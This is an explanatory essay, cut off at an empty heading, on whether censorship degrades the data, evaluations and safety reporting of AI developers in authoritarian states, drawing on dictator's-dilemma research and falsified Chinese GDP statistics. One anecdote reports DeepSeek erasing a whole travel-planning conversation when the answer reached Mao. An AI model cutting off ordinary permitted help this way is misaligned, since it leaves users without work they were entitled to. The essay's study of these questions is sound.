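# Does censorship degrade the data and feedback that authoritarian AI developers rely on?

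## The claim, and where an AI developer gets its information

Censorship is the removal, blocking or prevention of content at the demand of a state, though companies often carry it out. Governments use it to keep information from the public, but it may also deprive the government itself of information. People who fear punishment stop complaining, and officials who fear for their careers report good news to their superiors, so the ruler has trouble finding out what people think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma.

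In the past few years, political scientists have begun to ask whether AI developers in authoritarian states, above all in China, suffer from the same problem. Developers might, because they make modern AI largely out of other people's information. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, learns from trillions of words that strangers wrote. The company that builds it then depends on ratings, test results and complaints to find out whether it works. Fear or deletion could distort both the training text and this feedback.

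Many commentators expected the opposite. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, describe a policy debate in which China, with more than a billion citizens and weak protection against state surveillance, seemed certain to win any competition that depended on data. The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee had likened data to oil and China to OPEC. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that machine learning would turn the centralisation of information, a great weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships, into an advantage. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, gives the three political scientists' answer, which is that officials will massage figures that affect their careers, and a system that learns from those figures will reproduce the distortions. Authoritarian states also have fewer open critics to notice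 when a system's errors start to reinforce themselves. Farrell cautioned that the essay's bold statements were "plausibility claims".

Yang and Roberts (2023) named the problem in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*. They used the term broadly. Censored text from autocracies can shape models that companies build in democracies, while open text from democracies helps autocracies build tools of repression. Yang uses the term more narrowly in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, which argues that citizens under repression watch what they say, so more repression leaves less useful data for training AI. The Hong Kong activist and former legislator Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, applies this argument to the software that deletes posts on Chinese platforms. Users hold back or switch to puns and code words, so the software has too few plain examples of dissent to recognise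 new ones.

Yang's narrow version and Law's restatement are both about AI that a state uses for control. A program that detects dissent needs examples of the speech that censorship removes, so one would expect censorship to damage it most. Chatbots and coding assistants do other jobs and use other sources of data. It is an open question whether the argument also applies to them, and it has to be answered stage by stage.

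### Three claims that can come apart

Applied to AI developers in general, the worry contains three separate claims. The first is that censorship makes a model less accurate or less capable. The second is that it distorts evaluation, the testing of what a model can do or how it behaves, so that the developer's own tests mislead the developer. The third is that it weakens safety oversight, in which developers, regulators and outsiders find, report and correct dangerous behaviour, because people who see a danger keep quiet and nobody fixes it.

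Any of these can be true while the others are false. A company could train an excellent model, largely on foreign text, and still not learn about its failures in use because the customers who saw them are afraid to report them. Or developers might deliberately train a model to repeat official history. A historian would call that model worse, but nothing is wrong with the developers' information.

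### How a model gets built, and who supplies what

An AI developer starts with a training corpus, the text or other data from which a model learns. Most of the people who wrote it never knew they were contributing. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, gives an unusually full list of sources, including Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site StackExchange, American patents, proceedings of the European Parliament, medical papers and several huge crawls of the open web. Chinese companies give less detail. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), made up of web pages, mathematics, computer code, and long documents such as scientific papers. Zhipu AI lists web pages, code-hosting sites, books and papers in *GLM-5* (2026). Its engineers picked out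 web pages with useful knowledge using a classifier tuned partly on entries from Wikipedia, which the Chinese state blocks.

*Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) describes several ways censorship gets into such a corpus. Censors delete posts, ban accounts and block reporting on certain topics. Citizens censor themselves. Governments also add text through automated accounts and paid commenters who pose as ordinary users. These practices affect what people write inside the country, but have much less effect on an American patent or a page of algebra. Developers then filter the data themselves. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains, companies routinely remove duplicates and harmful material before training, and a state can dictate part of what counts as harmful.

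A growing share of the training corpus has no human author. Roughly 10 trillion of *K2-Horizon*'s training tokens are synthetic, and many were generated by two other models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it passes on the older model's information along with any gaps in it. It also gives a developer a way around a shortage of honest text in its own country.

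Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. It adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next in the corpus. This means minimizing the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the next token and the rest is the text before it. No information comes from outside the corpus, and nobody judges whether a sentence is true. The model therefore learns what the writers in its corpus tend to say, which is a fair guide to the facts on most subjects but not all.

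Post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model answers, uses two kinds of signal. Bengio and colleagues distinguish reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences decide which answers the training rewards, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits work such as mathematics and code. Human raters can be afraid, and someone who thinks a politically awkward answer is correct may still rate a bland one higher. Verifiable rewards come from tests, such as checking a sum or running a program, so nobody has to risk their career by admitting that an answer is correct.

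A large middle ground of essays, advice and conversation lies between these, and it has no simple test. For such tasks, DeepSeek's engineers have the model grade answers against a written rubric, with what *DeepSeek-V4* describes as a minimal set of human annotations. This means fewer nervous raters, but it also gives more power to whoever writes the rubric. If that person is cautious, their caution affects every answer.

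Then the developer tests the result, relying on the people who write the test questions and the staff who run them. DeepSeek compared its pretrained models in an internal framework, using mostly public question sets in English and Chinese. Outsiders can repeat that kind of test when the company releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues describe a general problem in the field, an "evaluation gap" in which scores before release overstate how useful a system is in practice. Inflated test results from a Chinese company are therefore not enough to show an effect of censorship. One would have to show that its results are more inflated than other companies' results, or that people had a political reason to leave out the bad ones.

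The last source is reports from use. After release, companies collect feedback from users, track performance and repair what they can. Employees, client firms, journalists and security researchers also notice failures. Safety oversight relies heavily on these reports. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the same expert report, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, highlights incident reporting and capability evaluations among other practices. Much of the information from use is reported upward, by subordinates to the superiors who judge them, so this channel looks more like the ruler's than a developer's other channels do.

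### Losing data at random and losing it selectively

Every corpus is incomplete, but an incomplete corpus can still be a good one if the missing part doesn't differ much from the part that remains. *Impact of Biases in Big Data* (Glauner, Valtchev and State, 2018) uses the 1936 American presidential election to show how little volume alone can help. The magazine *The Literary Digest* collected 2.3 million questionnaires and predicted the wrong result, while the pollster George Gallup predicted the right one with about 3,000 people.

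The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, worked out why. When someone estimates a population average from a sample, the error equals

ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is how much people differ from one another, and ρ is the correlation between whether a person answers and what the person would say. If answers go missing at random, ρ is close to zero and a large sample is very accurate. If they go missing selectively, ρ does not shrink as more answers come in, and Meng warns that more data then makes us more confident in a wrong estimate. His example is the American election of 2016. Suppose 2.3 million people, one percent of eligible voters, truthfully state their preference, and ρ is only 0.005 in size. The resulting estimate is about as good as one from 400 people chosen at random. *Big Data+Small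 Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) finds that a gap of 0.1 percentage points in response rates is enough to produce this correlation, with about 0.95 percent of Trump voters answering and 1.05 percent of everyone else.

The same thing can happen to text. Suppose people write 1,000 posts about a factory accident, and half of them blame the local government. If a computer failure deletes 900 posts at random, about 50 of each kind remain, so a model trained on them has less data but in roughly the original proportions. If a censor instead deletes 450 posts, nine in ten of the critical ones, then 50 critical posts remain against 500 others, and criticism falls from half of the discussion to 9 percent. Collecting ten times as many posts under the same censor would not change that share.

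Meng's formula doesn't support much more than this. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that it applies only to estimating a population figure and doesn't account for measurement error, where people answer but the answer is wrong. A language model serves many goals, most of them unrelated to public opinion, and its developer can find other text. The formula is a good reason to doubt that a corpus of trillions of words must be big enough for gaps not to matter, but it doesn't measure how much gaps have harmed any model.

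The objection about measurement error raises a further distinction between missing text and false text. A model with little text on a subject guesses or repeats whatever account survives, whereas false text gives it a wrong answer to learn. The harm from false text again depends on whether the errors have a pattern. The K2 Team did not verify most of its synthetic text, arguing that a wrong sum is one bad token among thousands of good ones and amounts to ordinary noise. That argument is reasonable for errors without a pattern, but it doesn't apply to a false official account that many newspapers print in the same words, because a model will learn that account as it learns any other regularity.

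A false report about a system is a different problem from flawed training data. If a tester records a pass for a model that failed, the training data and the model stay the same, but the tester's superiors now have a false belief about the model, which affects what they will allow it to do. Someone would have to run the test again to correct that belief, because better training data would not.

### Three questions for every case

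These distinctions suggest three questions about any information a developer relies on. Is it politically sensitive? Does the person who supplies it lose by telling the truth? Is there an independent check, meaning something or someone outside that person's control that would expose a falsehood?

There is little reason to expect censorship to spoil the results of a programming exercise with automatic tests, because the subject isn't politically sensitive, nobody stands to lose from a correct answer, and the tests can check it. A chatbot's answer about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square is extremely sensitive, and a developer in China has a great deal to lose by letting the model answer truthfully, but any historian abroad can check what it says. A laboratory's private account to its funders of why a prototype failed may contain no politics, but the people who wrote it still stand to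 lose money and standing, and perhaps nobody else saw the trial. That report may be the least reliable of the three, even though no censor has touched it. A laboratory in California could have written the same report, so a distorted report from an authoritarian state doesn't by itself show that authoritarianism distorted it.

### Why China, and worse than what?

Most of the evidence concerns China because few other authoritarian states have leading AI developers to study. Of the twelve language systems that Bengio and colleagues list as examples, five come from Chinese companies and none from any other authoritarian country. According to Yang, more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China and eight in ten Russian speakers live in Russia, so anyone who wants a lot of text in either language must take most of it from an internet that one government polices. The K2 Team works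 in the United Arab Emirates, which is also authoritarian, but the team's corpus comes mainly from foreign sources that Emirati censors have little control over. Findings about China may therefore not apply to the Emirates.

"Worse" also needs a comparison, and researchers use two. The first compares a model with the same model developed without censorship. Of the two, this one isolates the effect of censorship, but it is hard to do with a leading system. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and no company has much reason to pay for a second version just to measure that effect. Researchers can make the comparison with small models, or by changing one part of the development process at a time.

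The other comparison, with foreign rivals, is hard to interpret because Chinese and American companies differ in their chips, money and engineers as well as in the censorship they face. They also learn from each other's published work. A Chinese model that trails an American one may do so only because it had less computing power. If a Chinese model matches an American one, as several nearly do in mathematics and coding, censorship may still have made it worse than it would have been, or may have had no effect.

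## The dictator's dilemma and its critics

Dictators usually have enormous power over their people, but Wintrobe (1998) points out in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that they can't use threats or money to find out what those people really think. A ruler can't know whether his subjects worship him sincerely or because he commands it. He has the same problem with reports from his officials. An official who has learned that bad news brings trouble will report that his province is calm whether or not it is, so his superior can't tell from the report alone whether the province is calm.

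Wintrobe gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities that held musical contests sent him all their prizes, and the delegates who brought them got early audiences and dinner invitations. Some begged him to sing and applauded wildly, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. The delegates praised him because they wanted favours, without needing to be threatened, and such praise is about as useful as praise given out of fear.

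Wintrobe argues that a dictator becomes less secure as he becomes more powerful. Subjects know that the ruler can punish them for what they say. The more they fear him, the more carefully they hide their dislike, and the less he learns from their open support. In Wintrobe's account, the ruler has no better source than what people say and do where he can see them. A ruler who can't tell his friends from his enemies is in danger because he won't see a revolt or a coup coming. Few critics dispute that frightened people hide their views. They argue about whether the ruler lacks other sources of information and whether ignorance makes him less safe.

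In *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, Wintrobe (2001) argues that a dictator can't rely on repression alone because he never knows how much support he has, and that successful dictators also win the loyalty of at least some groups. This loyalty may keep a ruler in power, but it gives him little information, and it may last only as long as the rewards he provides.

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people publicly express a view that differs from the one they hold privately. In his account, each person weighs the discomfort of lying against the punishment for telling the truth, so more people lie when punishments grow. Their lies mislead their neighbours as well as the ruler. Someone who hates the government but sees his neighbours applauding it may think that hardly anyone agrees with him. Once a few people protest, others discover that they are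 not alone in their views, and a government that looked secure for decades can fall within days. Unlike silence, which only leaves gaps in the written record, preference falsification adds false text to it.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist ruler of Romania. In August 1968 he denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia to tens of thousands of cheering people in central Bucharest. In late 1989 he spoke in the same square to a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled, and it jeered him. Video of the speech shows his shock, and he and his wife were dead within four days.

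Fear is only one reason a ruler hears so little. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, find it surprising that dictators, who need good information to survive, almost always end up in an "informational vacuum" among loyal but incompetent subordinates. They argue that a dictator's successor may decide whether he lives, whereas a new leader in a democracy can do little to the last one. A dictator therefore wants loyalty above all in anyone who could replace him. An able deputy would give better advice but be more dangerous if he turned. This is harder to fix than fear, because a ruler who promised never to punish bad news would still get poor reports from people who don't know what is going on.

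### A game between a ruler and an opposition

Gehlbach, Luo, Anton Shirikov and Dmitriy Vorobyev modeled Wintrobe's argument as a game to test whether his conclusion follows. The two players, a ruler and an opposition, each value holding power at 1. The ruler is either popular or unpopular with the citizens. Neither player knows which, but both initially believe he is popular with probability p.

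The ruler and the opposition then see a public signal of support or discontent, such as the mood of a crowd. Next the ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces. The opposition sees his choice and decides whether to challenge him, which subtracts k from its payoff. The ruler loses power only if he is unpopular, has not mobilised and faces a challenge.

How repressive the regime is affects two things. It makes mobilising cheaper, because the forces are already on the payroll. A ruler who mobilises always survives, and after paying for it he is left with π, which rises towards 1 as repression grows. Repression also spoils the signal. A popular ruler always sees support, but an unpopular one sees it too with probability q, because some citizens falsify their preferences, and q also rises towards 1. After a show of support, both players work out by Bayes' rule that the ruler is popular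 with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

If the crowd jeers, both players know that the ruler is unpopular. He mobilises and the opposition stays at home. He faces no dilemma, because mobilising was his only sensible choice. A dilemma can arise when the crowd applauds. The opposition will then challenge a ruler who has not mobilised if it believes the chance that he is unpopular is above k. If it would, the ruler must either mobilise, and perhaps pay to put down a threat that doesn't exist, or save the money and risk losing power.

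To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular (p = 0.4) and a challenge reduces the opposition's payoff by 0.3. The table gives three levels of repression.

| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler sees support (q) | Payoff from mobilising (π) | Belief that he is popular, after support | What the players do after support | Chance of keeping power overall | Ruler's average payoff |
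|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.2 | 0.2 | 77% | Ruler doesn't mobilise, opposition doesn't challenge | 100% | 0.62 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.4 | 57% | Ruler doesn't mobilise, opposition challenges | 70% | 0.52 |
| Heavy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 43% | Ruler mobilises, opposition doesn't challenge | 100% | 0.80 |

Under light repression, applause is fairly good evidence that the ruler is popular. The opposition thinks there is only a 23 percent chance that he is unpopular, which is too low to justify a challenge. Under moderate repression that chance is 43 percent, so the opposition will challenge. The ruler could mobilise troops for a certain payoff of 0.4, but he has a 57 percent chance of surviving without them, so he takes the risk and loses 43 times in 100. Under heavy repression, the ruler learns almost nothing from the applause. He mobilises because he gives up so little by doing so, and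 he never falls, although 43 times in 100 he was popular and didn't need the troops.

So repression does not always leave the ruler less secure. In the example, he loses security as repression goes from light to moderate but regains it when repression is heavy, which is when he knows least and is best off. The dangerous middle range exists only if the ruler was fairly unlikely to be popular to begin with. On this account, Wintrobe was right that repression reduces the information a ruler gets, but a ruler with enough police can stay secure despite knowing less.

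The ruler can also hold an election that he partly controls. In the moderate case, his best plan is one that he always wins when he is popular and wins 57 percent of the time when he is not. This raises his overall chance of keeping power from 70 to 87 percent. If he rigged the election any further, the opposition would stop believing the result. The published version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), notes the paradox that manipulating information in this way can allow for more repression. According to the 2024 version, this happens when building a repressive state is neither very easy nor very hard. Where building one is easy, elections can reduce repression instead.

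The model leaves out a lot. Egorov and Sonin warn that a two-player game no more describes a real dictatorship than a game between a boss and an employee describes a large firm. Gehlbach and colleagues don't estimate q or π for any country, so "moderate" only means the range in which the gamble is worth taking, and we can't say where Romania fell on the scale. They also use a single measure of repression for both effects, which rules out a state that has a large police force but lets people complain. Their ruler is uncertain about his popularity, but he knows q, so he knows exactly how uncertain he ought to be. Ceauşescu's shock suggests that real rulers can be wrong about that too.

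The ruler in the basic model also sees only the same signal as the opposition. He has no private sources such as informers, whereas real dictators employ a great many of them.

### What the communist archives hold

Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist at Tulane University, thinks that some dictators did find out what people thought. In *Martin Dimitrov on 'Dictatorship and Information'*, he told Marquis (2023) that single-party communist regimes last longer on average than any other kind of autocracy, which he takes to suggest that they found ways around the dilemma. This is weak evidence by itself, since regimes can last for other reasons, and Gehlbach and colleagues' heavily repressive ruler lasts without knowing anything. Dimitrov's better evidence comes from thirty archival collections, most importantly on China and Bulgaria. He also did about a hundred interviews and read about a hundred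 memoirs, but he gave little weight to either, because few of the people he met knew the whole system and memoirists forget things or make them up. He wanted documents that officials had written for one another and never expected outsiders to read. In these, he says, governments discussed their difficulties in judging discontent "with remarkable honesty".

The documents describe three main channels, which are the secret police, the Communist Party and internal media. The Party had members throughout society and also coordinated the other collectors. Internal media reporters investigate discontent and now follow social media too, but they write classified reports for officials instead of the public. Some of these reports reach the top leaders. Dimitrov argues that rulers prefer these channels because elections, protests and a freer press would also inform the public and help opponents organise.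 Gehlbach and colleagues instead describe a ruler who wants the opposition to see the election result so that it will be discouraged.

Dimitrov doesn't claim that secret channels are always accurate. People who know they are being watched may put on an act, so information that the state extracts from them is prone to error. Complaints are more reliable because a citizen who petitions the government usually wants something, such as wages paid on time, and has no reason to lie about it. In *What the Party Wanted to Know*, Dimitrov treats such complaints in communist Bulgaria as a "barometer of public opinion".

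People only complain, however, if they expect an answer. Complaining has never been easier, with more than half of all petitions in most Chinese provinces now arriving online, and as many as 80 percent in some, yet the rate of petitioning keeps falling. Dimitrov's explanation is that officials respond less and citizens have noticed. For the government, protest is a poor substitute for petitions. Dimitrov and a former student analysed 65,000 Chinese protests from 2013 to 2016, when the data end because the authorities detained the man collecting them. They found that police were present at most of the protests and used force at more than a tenth, while compromise was very rare.

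Some regimes fell despite having good information. Matovski (2024), in *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information*, a review of Dimitrov's book, cites Todor Zhivkov, the last long-serving communist leader of Bulgaria. Zhivkov was very well informed about public discontent and knew that members of his own Politburo were plotting to remove him. He still fell. The plotters had also been reading the security services' reports, and the evidence of growing discontent in them emboldened the plotters to act. Erich Honecker in East Germany also fell despite having a highly proficient surveillance system. Dimitrov argues that these governments could not run advanced industrial societies well enough to keep their side of the bargain with their citizens, and that China's less sophisticated police state survived because a mainly rural society was easier to rule.

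This is hard to reconcile with Egorov and Sonin's claim that dictators almost always end up in an information vacuum. Archives can only show what officials wrote down, so they may make a system look better informed than it was. But Zhivkov did know about the plot, and the disagreement is partly about which dictatorships are meant. Dimitrov says that every autocracy has a secret police, but only communist regimes have internal journalism, and ruling parties elsewhere are smaller and have less reach. It may also matter whether officials are reporting on themselves, like the local leaders in Jeremy Wallace's work on Chinese growth figures, since a journalist who describes another department's failure has less to hide.

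### Harari and his critics

These systems used vast numbers of people to collect and read reports. Harari predicted in 2018 that machines would soon do this much better. He told National Geographic that the United States won the Cold War partly because its distributed system made better economic and political decisions than the concentrated Soviet one, but that distributed systems won't necessarily always win, since the advantage has shifted back and forth with technology. Harari (2018) argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* that AI could shift it towards dictatorship. As Farrell summarises the argument, a government could collect data on everything its subjects say and do, then use machine learning to work out what they want and to manipulate them.

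The political scientist Molly Roberts told Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that automated surveillance might let a government rely less on people whose incentives differ from its own. A security officer who fears for his career may leave unrest out of his reports, but a program that reads the messages people send in his province could still report it.

Farrell and colleagues replied in 2022 that such a program would still learn from figures that officials had adjusted. The errors can also compound. If software sends safety inspectors to the districts that report the most accidents, a district whose officials hide accidents gets fewer inspectors. Fewer accidents then come to light there, and the next year's figures seem to justify sending even fewer inspectors. This can happen in a democracy too, but there a journalist or an opposition politician may point it out. An earlier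 version of the argument, carried by The Living Library, adds that the leader's ideology and a belief in the magic of machine learning may reinforce each other, since subordinates are already reluctant to correct a leader whose policies are heading for disaster.

The two sides were partly talking about different data. Harari's case is stronger for records that nobody has to write, such as where a phone has been or what its owner bought, because officials can't easily distort them. Farrell and colleagues' case is stronger for officials' reports and for things people say when they know the state is listening. Removing officials from the process doesn't reduce citizens' fear, and it may make people more careful as they learn how the new system works and adapt to it. Roberts calls this a game of cat and mouse. Even if a machine reads every message in a country, its data include only what people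 dared to write, a problem Yang later tested with a censorship model.

### From the ruler's popularity to the developer's model

This debate is about rulers, who want to know what people think of them. An AI developer wants to know what its model can do, where it fails and whether it is dangerous. Wintrobe's premises were about the ruler's problem and may not fit the developer's.

The premise that people are afraid applies only partly to AI development. Hardly any of the people who wrote a developer's training text were thinking about the developer, let alone afraid of it. Chinese writers do have reason to fear the state, but mainly when they write about subjects it cares about. Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China, told Truex that Chinese models perform really well in many domains and that most of what they do is unrelated to politics. But she also warned that politics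 can interrupt ordinary tasks. She once asked DeepSeek about visiting the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and when the answer reached Mao Zedong, the whole conversation vanished, including the ticket details she needed. Nobody knows how often this happens, but DeepSeek's engineers could reproduce the failure in a few minutes if they wanted to.

Wintrobe's premise that a ruler has no better source than people who may lie to him mostly fails for AI developers. A ruler's popularity exists only in those people's minds, but a model runs on the developer's own computers, where an engineer can ask it the same question ten thousand times in different words without anyone having to risk speaking honestly. Developers can also use text from abroad to teach a model subjects such as algebra, whereas foreigners can't tell a dictator how popular he is at home.

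The premise does hold for facts that reach the developer or its regulator only through other people. A client may discover that the model fails at a task the developer never thought to test. A tester may find something dangerous that the managers lack the time and expertise to look for themselves. If these people would suffer for reporting such problems, the managers are in much the same position as a superior whose officers always report calm.

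Gehlbach and colleagues' formula for belief applies to AI developers because it covers any report that people may falsify. Most of the rest of their game doesn't apply, including the results about elections and survival, because no opposition is waiting to overthrow a developer that misjudges its model. Suppose that 80 percent of the models a company tests are safe, and that safe models always get a clean report. If the staff hide 10 percent of dangerous results, a clean report should raise the managers' confidence that a model is safe from 80 to 98 percent. If they hide 90 percent, it should raise it only to 82 percent, which makes the report almost worthless. Managers who don't know how much their staff hide may feel 98 percent sure when they have reason to be only 82 percent sure. Like the ruler, they can err in two ways, by holding back a safe model or by releasing a dangerous one. Unlike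 the ruler, they can often pay someone else to repeat the test.

Egorov and Sonin's account of why dictators appoint loyal incompetents applies poorly to companies that compete. An able engineer poses no threat to the chief executive's life, and a firm that hired people only for their loyalty would soon build worse models than its rivals. The account fits a state laboratory or a regulator better, especially where a political superior makes the appointments and nobody outside can check the work.

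Dimitrov's evidence may be the most useful for thinking about developers. A programmer whose coding assistant produces broken code has the same reason to be honest as a citizen who hasn't received his wages, because both want the problem fixed. Developers in China will therefore probably hear about ordinary faults as long as they act on complaints, but hear less about faults that are risky to mention. Zhivkov's fall shows that hearing about a problem isn't enough to fix it. A developer may know that its model gives false answers about history but be unable to correct them because the state requires them. The channels that informed communist leaders were also secret. A developer or ministry could learn a great deal about a dangerous model through similar confidential reports, while customers, independent researchers and foreign governments learned nothing.

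## Falsified local statistics in China

For decades Chinese leaders have judged local officials partly by economic growth, and for most of that time the officials' own governments produced the growth figures. Officials who want promotion therefore have a reason to overstate growth. This can corrupt the data without any censorship, through false reports rather than missing text. The problem is unusually easy to study because researchers can compare the reports with records from power stations, tax offices and satellites.

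### Why officials alter the figures

*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains that local statistical bureaus formally belong to the National Bureau of Statistics in Beijing, but local governments fund them and decide whom to promote in them, so statisticians work for the politicians who benefit from flattering figures. In a comment on the study, the economist Wei Xiong describes local government as a tournament in which officials of the same rank compete on economic performance. He thinks the tournament did a lot for China's growth but also gave officials a reason to cheat. He compares them with executives of listed companies who overstate their earnings, so the motive isn't unique to dictatorships. Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, adds that China has few other sources, such as a critical press or protests,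 that might reveal the truth.

Lying also costs money. In Xiong's model, a province collects tax on what its economy really produces, Y, but sends Beijing a share of what it reports, Y′. It keeps

t × Y − c × Y′

where t is the tax rate and c is the lower rate at which it pays Beijing. To use invented numbers, suppose a province produces 1,000 billion yuan, t is 20 percent and c is 10 percent. If it reports honestly, it keeps 100 billion. If it reports 1,100 billion, it keeps 90 billion. A leader with a promotion in sight may think that 10 billion of public money is a fair price, while one with no prospects probably won't. Some commentators even suspect fast-growing provinces such as Guangdong of reporting too little, to pay Beijing less and keep some growth in reserve.

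Senior officials know that local statistics are falsified. Good Authority's *Here's why it matters* recounts that in 2007 Li Keqiang, who then led Liaoning province and later became premier, told American diplomats that its output figures were "man-made". He tracked electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead. Railways charge by weight and banks charge interest, so they had a reason to record freight and loans accurately.

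The National Bureau of Statistics also revises the local figures down. After 2006 the provinces' reported output added up to about 5 percent more than the national total, and all of the excess was in industry. The bureau doesn't publish its corrections for each province. Xiong suspects that it doesn't want to embarrass provincial leaders, some of whom sit in the Politburo. The bureau also guards its monopoly on the figures. When economists discussed the Chen study, Eswar Prasad recalled a senior official who had calculated his own growth figures and presented them to China's cabinet. Two weeks later the bureau wrote to the official that no other institution could legally collect such data.

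Decisions based on falsified reports can be deadly. During the Great Leap Forward, regional leaders reported grain harvests that didn't exist. Xiong cites research that found the state then took too much grain from the countryside, and that in the first two years of the 1959–1961 famine it sent no relief while exporting grain. He doesn't expect anything like that to happen again, because the central government now has many other sources of information.

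### Electricity, taxes and light at night

Jeremy Wallace applied Li's advice to thirty provinces. For each year from 2000 to 2009, he subtracted the growth in a province's electricity consumption from the growth in its reported output. He expected the difference to widen in years when the province changed its governor or party secretary, because good figures help officials most when Beijing is deciding on their careers. It widened by about one percentage point in the annual data and by 1 to 1.5 points in quarterly data. The result held when Wallace controlled for the size of the service sector and growth in construction, to test whether outgoing leaders had instead produced real growth in activities that use little power, such as services. The design's main weakness is that it only compares some years with others, so it can't detect a province that exaggerated by the same amount every year.

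Chen and colleagues compared reported industrial output with revenue from value-added tax. Factories mostly paid this tax at 17 percent, and until 2016 three quarters of it went to Beijing, so a local government that invented tax revenue to match its invented output would have owed Beijing real money. If the tax rules and their enforcement don't change, revenue should grow about as fast as industrial output. Until about 2007 it grew faster, as collection improved. But it grew only about two thirds as fast as reported industrial output from 2010 to 2012 and half as fast in the next two years, and it shrank in 2015 and 2016. When the economists corrected industry, construction and trade in line with tax revenue, national growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year lower than the official rate. They concluded that local exaggeration had grown after 2008 while the national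 bureau's correction had stayed the same.

The economist David Dollar, in another comment on the study, thinks 1.8 points is too high. China changed its tax exemptions for exporters around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, which could have reduced revenue without any change in output. The study also includes a second estimate, based on a statistical model. The model was fitted to data up to 2008 on how each province's industry moved with indicators such as electricity use, rail freight and trade, then used to predict later years. One version puts the overstatement at 0.6 points. Almost all of the difference between the two methods comes from 2010 and 2011. For 2012 to 2016 they give 1.3 and 1.0 points, and Dollar accepts about 1 point. Much of the error came from ten provinces in the northeast and the interior, while the large coastal provinces had fairly good figures.

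Chang-Tai Hsieh, who co-wrote the study, said in the discussion that other countries' accounts contain discrepancies of similar size. Xiong warned that tax figures can be falsified too. Liaoning, Tianjin and Inner Mongolia have all admitted to inflating both tax revenue and output. Even these admissions may be unreliable, because they typically came from new leaders who could get more money from Beijing by making their province look poorer.

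Satellite images of lights at night, unlike electricity and tax figures, don't come from Chinese agencies. Luis Martinez, an economist at the University of Chicago, compared 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and found that the same increase in night light goes with a larger rise in reported output in autocracies than in democracies. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, the difference implies that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so that true growth of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez adds that the overstatement is concentrated in public investment and government spending. Governments don't inflate their trade figures, which outsiders can check.

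Lights may track output differently in different places even when no one falsifies the statistics. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) finds that the relationship depends partly on the size of the areas and on how unevenly activity is spread within them, and recommends estimating it separately for each country where it differs. Martinez used democracies as his baseline, so some other systematic difference between democratic and autocratic economies could be mistaken for falsification. He controlled for many such differences, including economic structure and level of development. He also found a larger gap where governments had more reason to exaggerate, which differences in lighting wouldn't explain. But his 35 percent figure is an average across many autocracies and may not hold for China.

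### Whether recent figures are still too high

China's official growth rate has matched other indicators much more closely since 2020 than it did before. In *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (2025), Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and two colleagues at the US Federal Reserve Board built one measure of the business cycle from industrial production, retail sales, property data, other countries' records of their exports to China and other indicators. By this measure, growth fell by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered, while the official figure barely moved. The two measures have been close since the start of the pandemic, and both showed growth of around 5 percent at the end of 2024. The economists conclude that the recent official figures don't appear to be too high.

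But their method takes the long-run trend from the official figures and uses the other indicators only for the swings around it. If the bureau added two percentage points to growth every year, the swings would still match. *The China Cyclical Activity Tracker*, from the San Francisco Fed, combines eight indicators and has the same limitation. Both are good for checking whether the bureau hides slumps, but they can't show whether it exaggerates growth by a steady amount.

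*China's Economy* (2025), by the research firm Rhodium Group, disputes the official figures and puts growth in 2025 at between 2.5 and 3 percent. Its best evidence is that two official series conflict. Spending on fixed assets was 11 percent lower from July to November than a year earlier, yet in the GDP accounts investment added 0.9 percentage points to growth in the third quarter. The two series define investment differently, but Rhodium doubts that this explains the gap. Rhodium's estimate relies on official data for consumption, trade and government spending, so it depends on judgements about which official numbers to believe.

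China's official GDP growth for 2025 was 5.0 percent, against a target of "about 5%". Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) compares this with an estimate from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, that is roughly one percentage point lower. Dollar also accepted an overstatement of about one point for the years after 2012. An overstatement of that size seems more plausible than Rhodium's much larger figure.

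### Air pollution before and after automatic monitors

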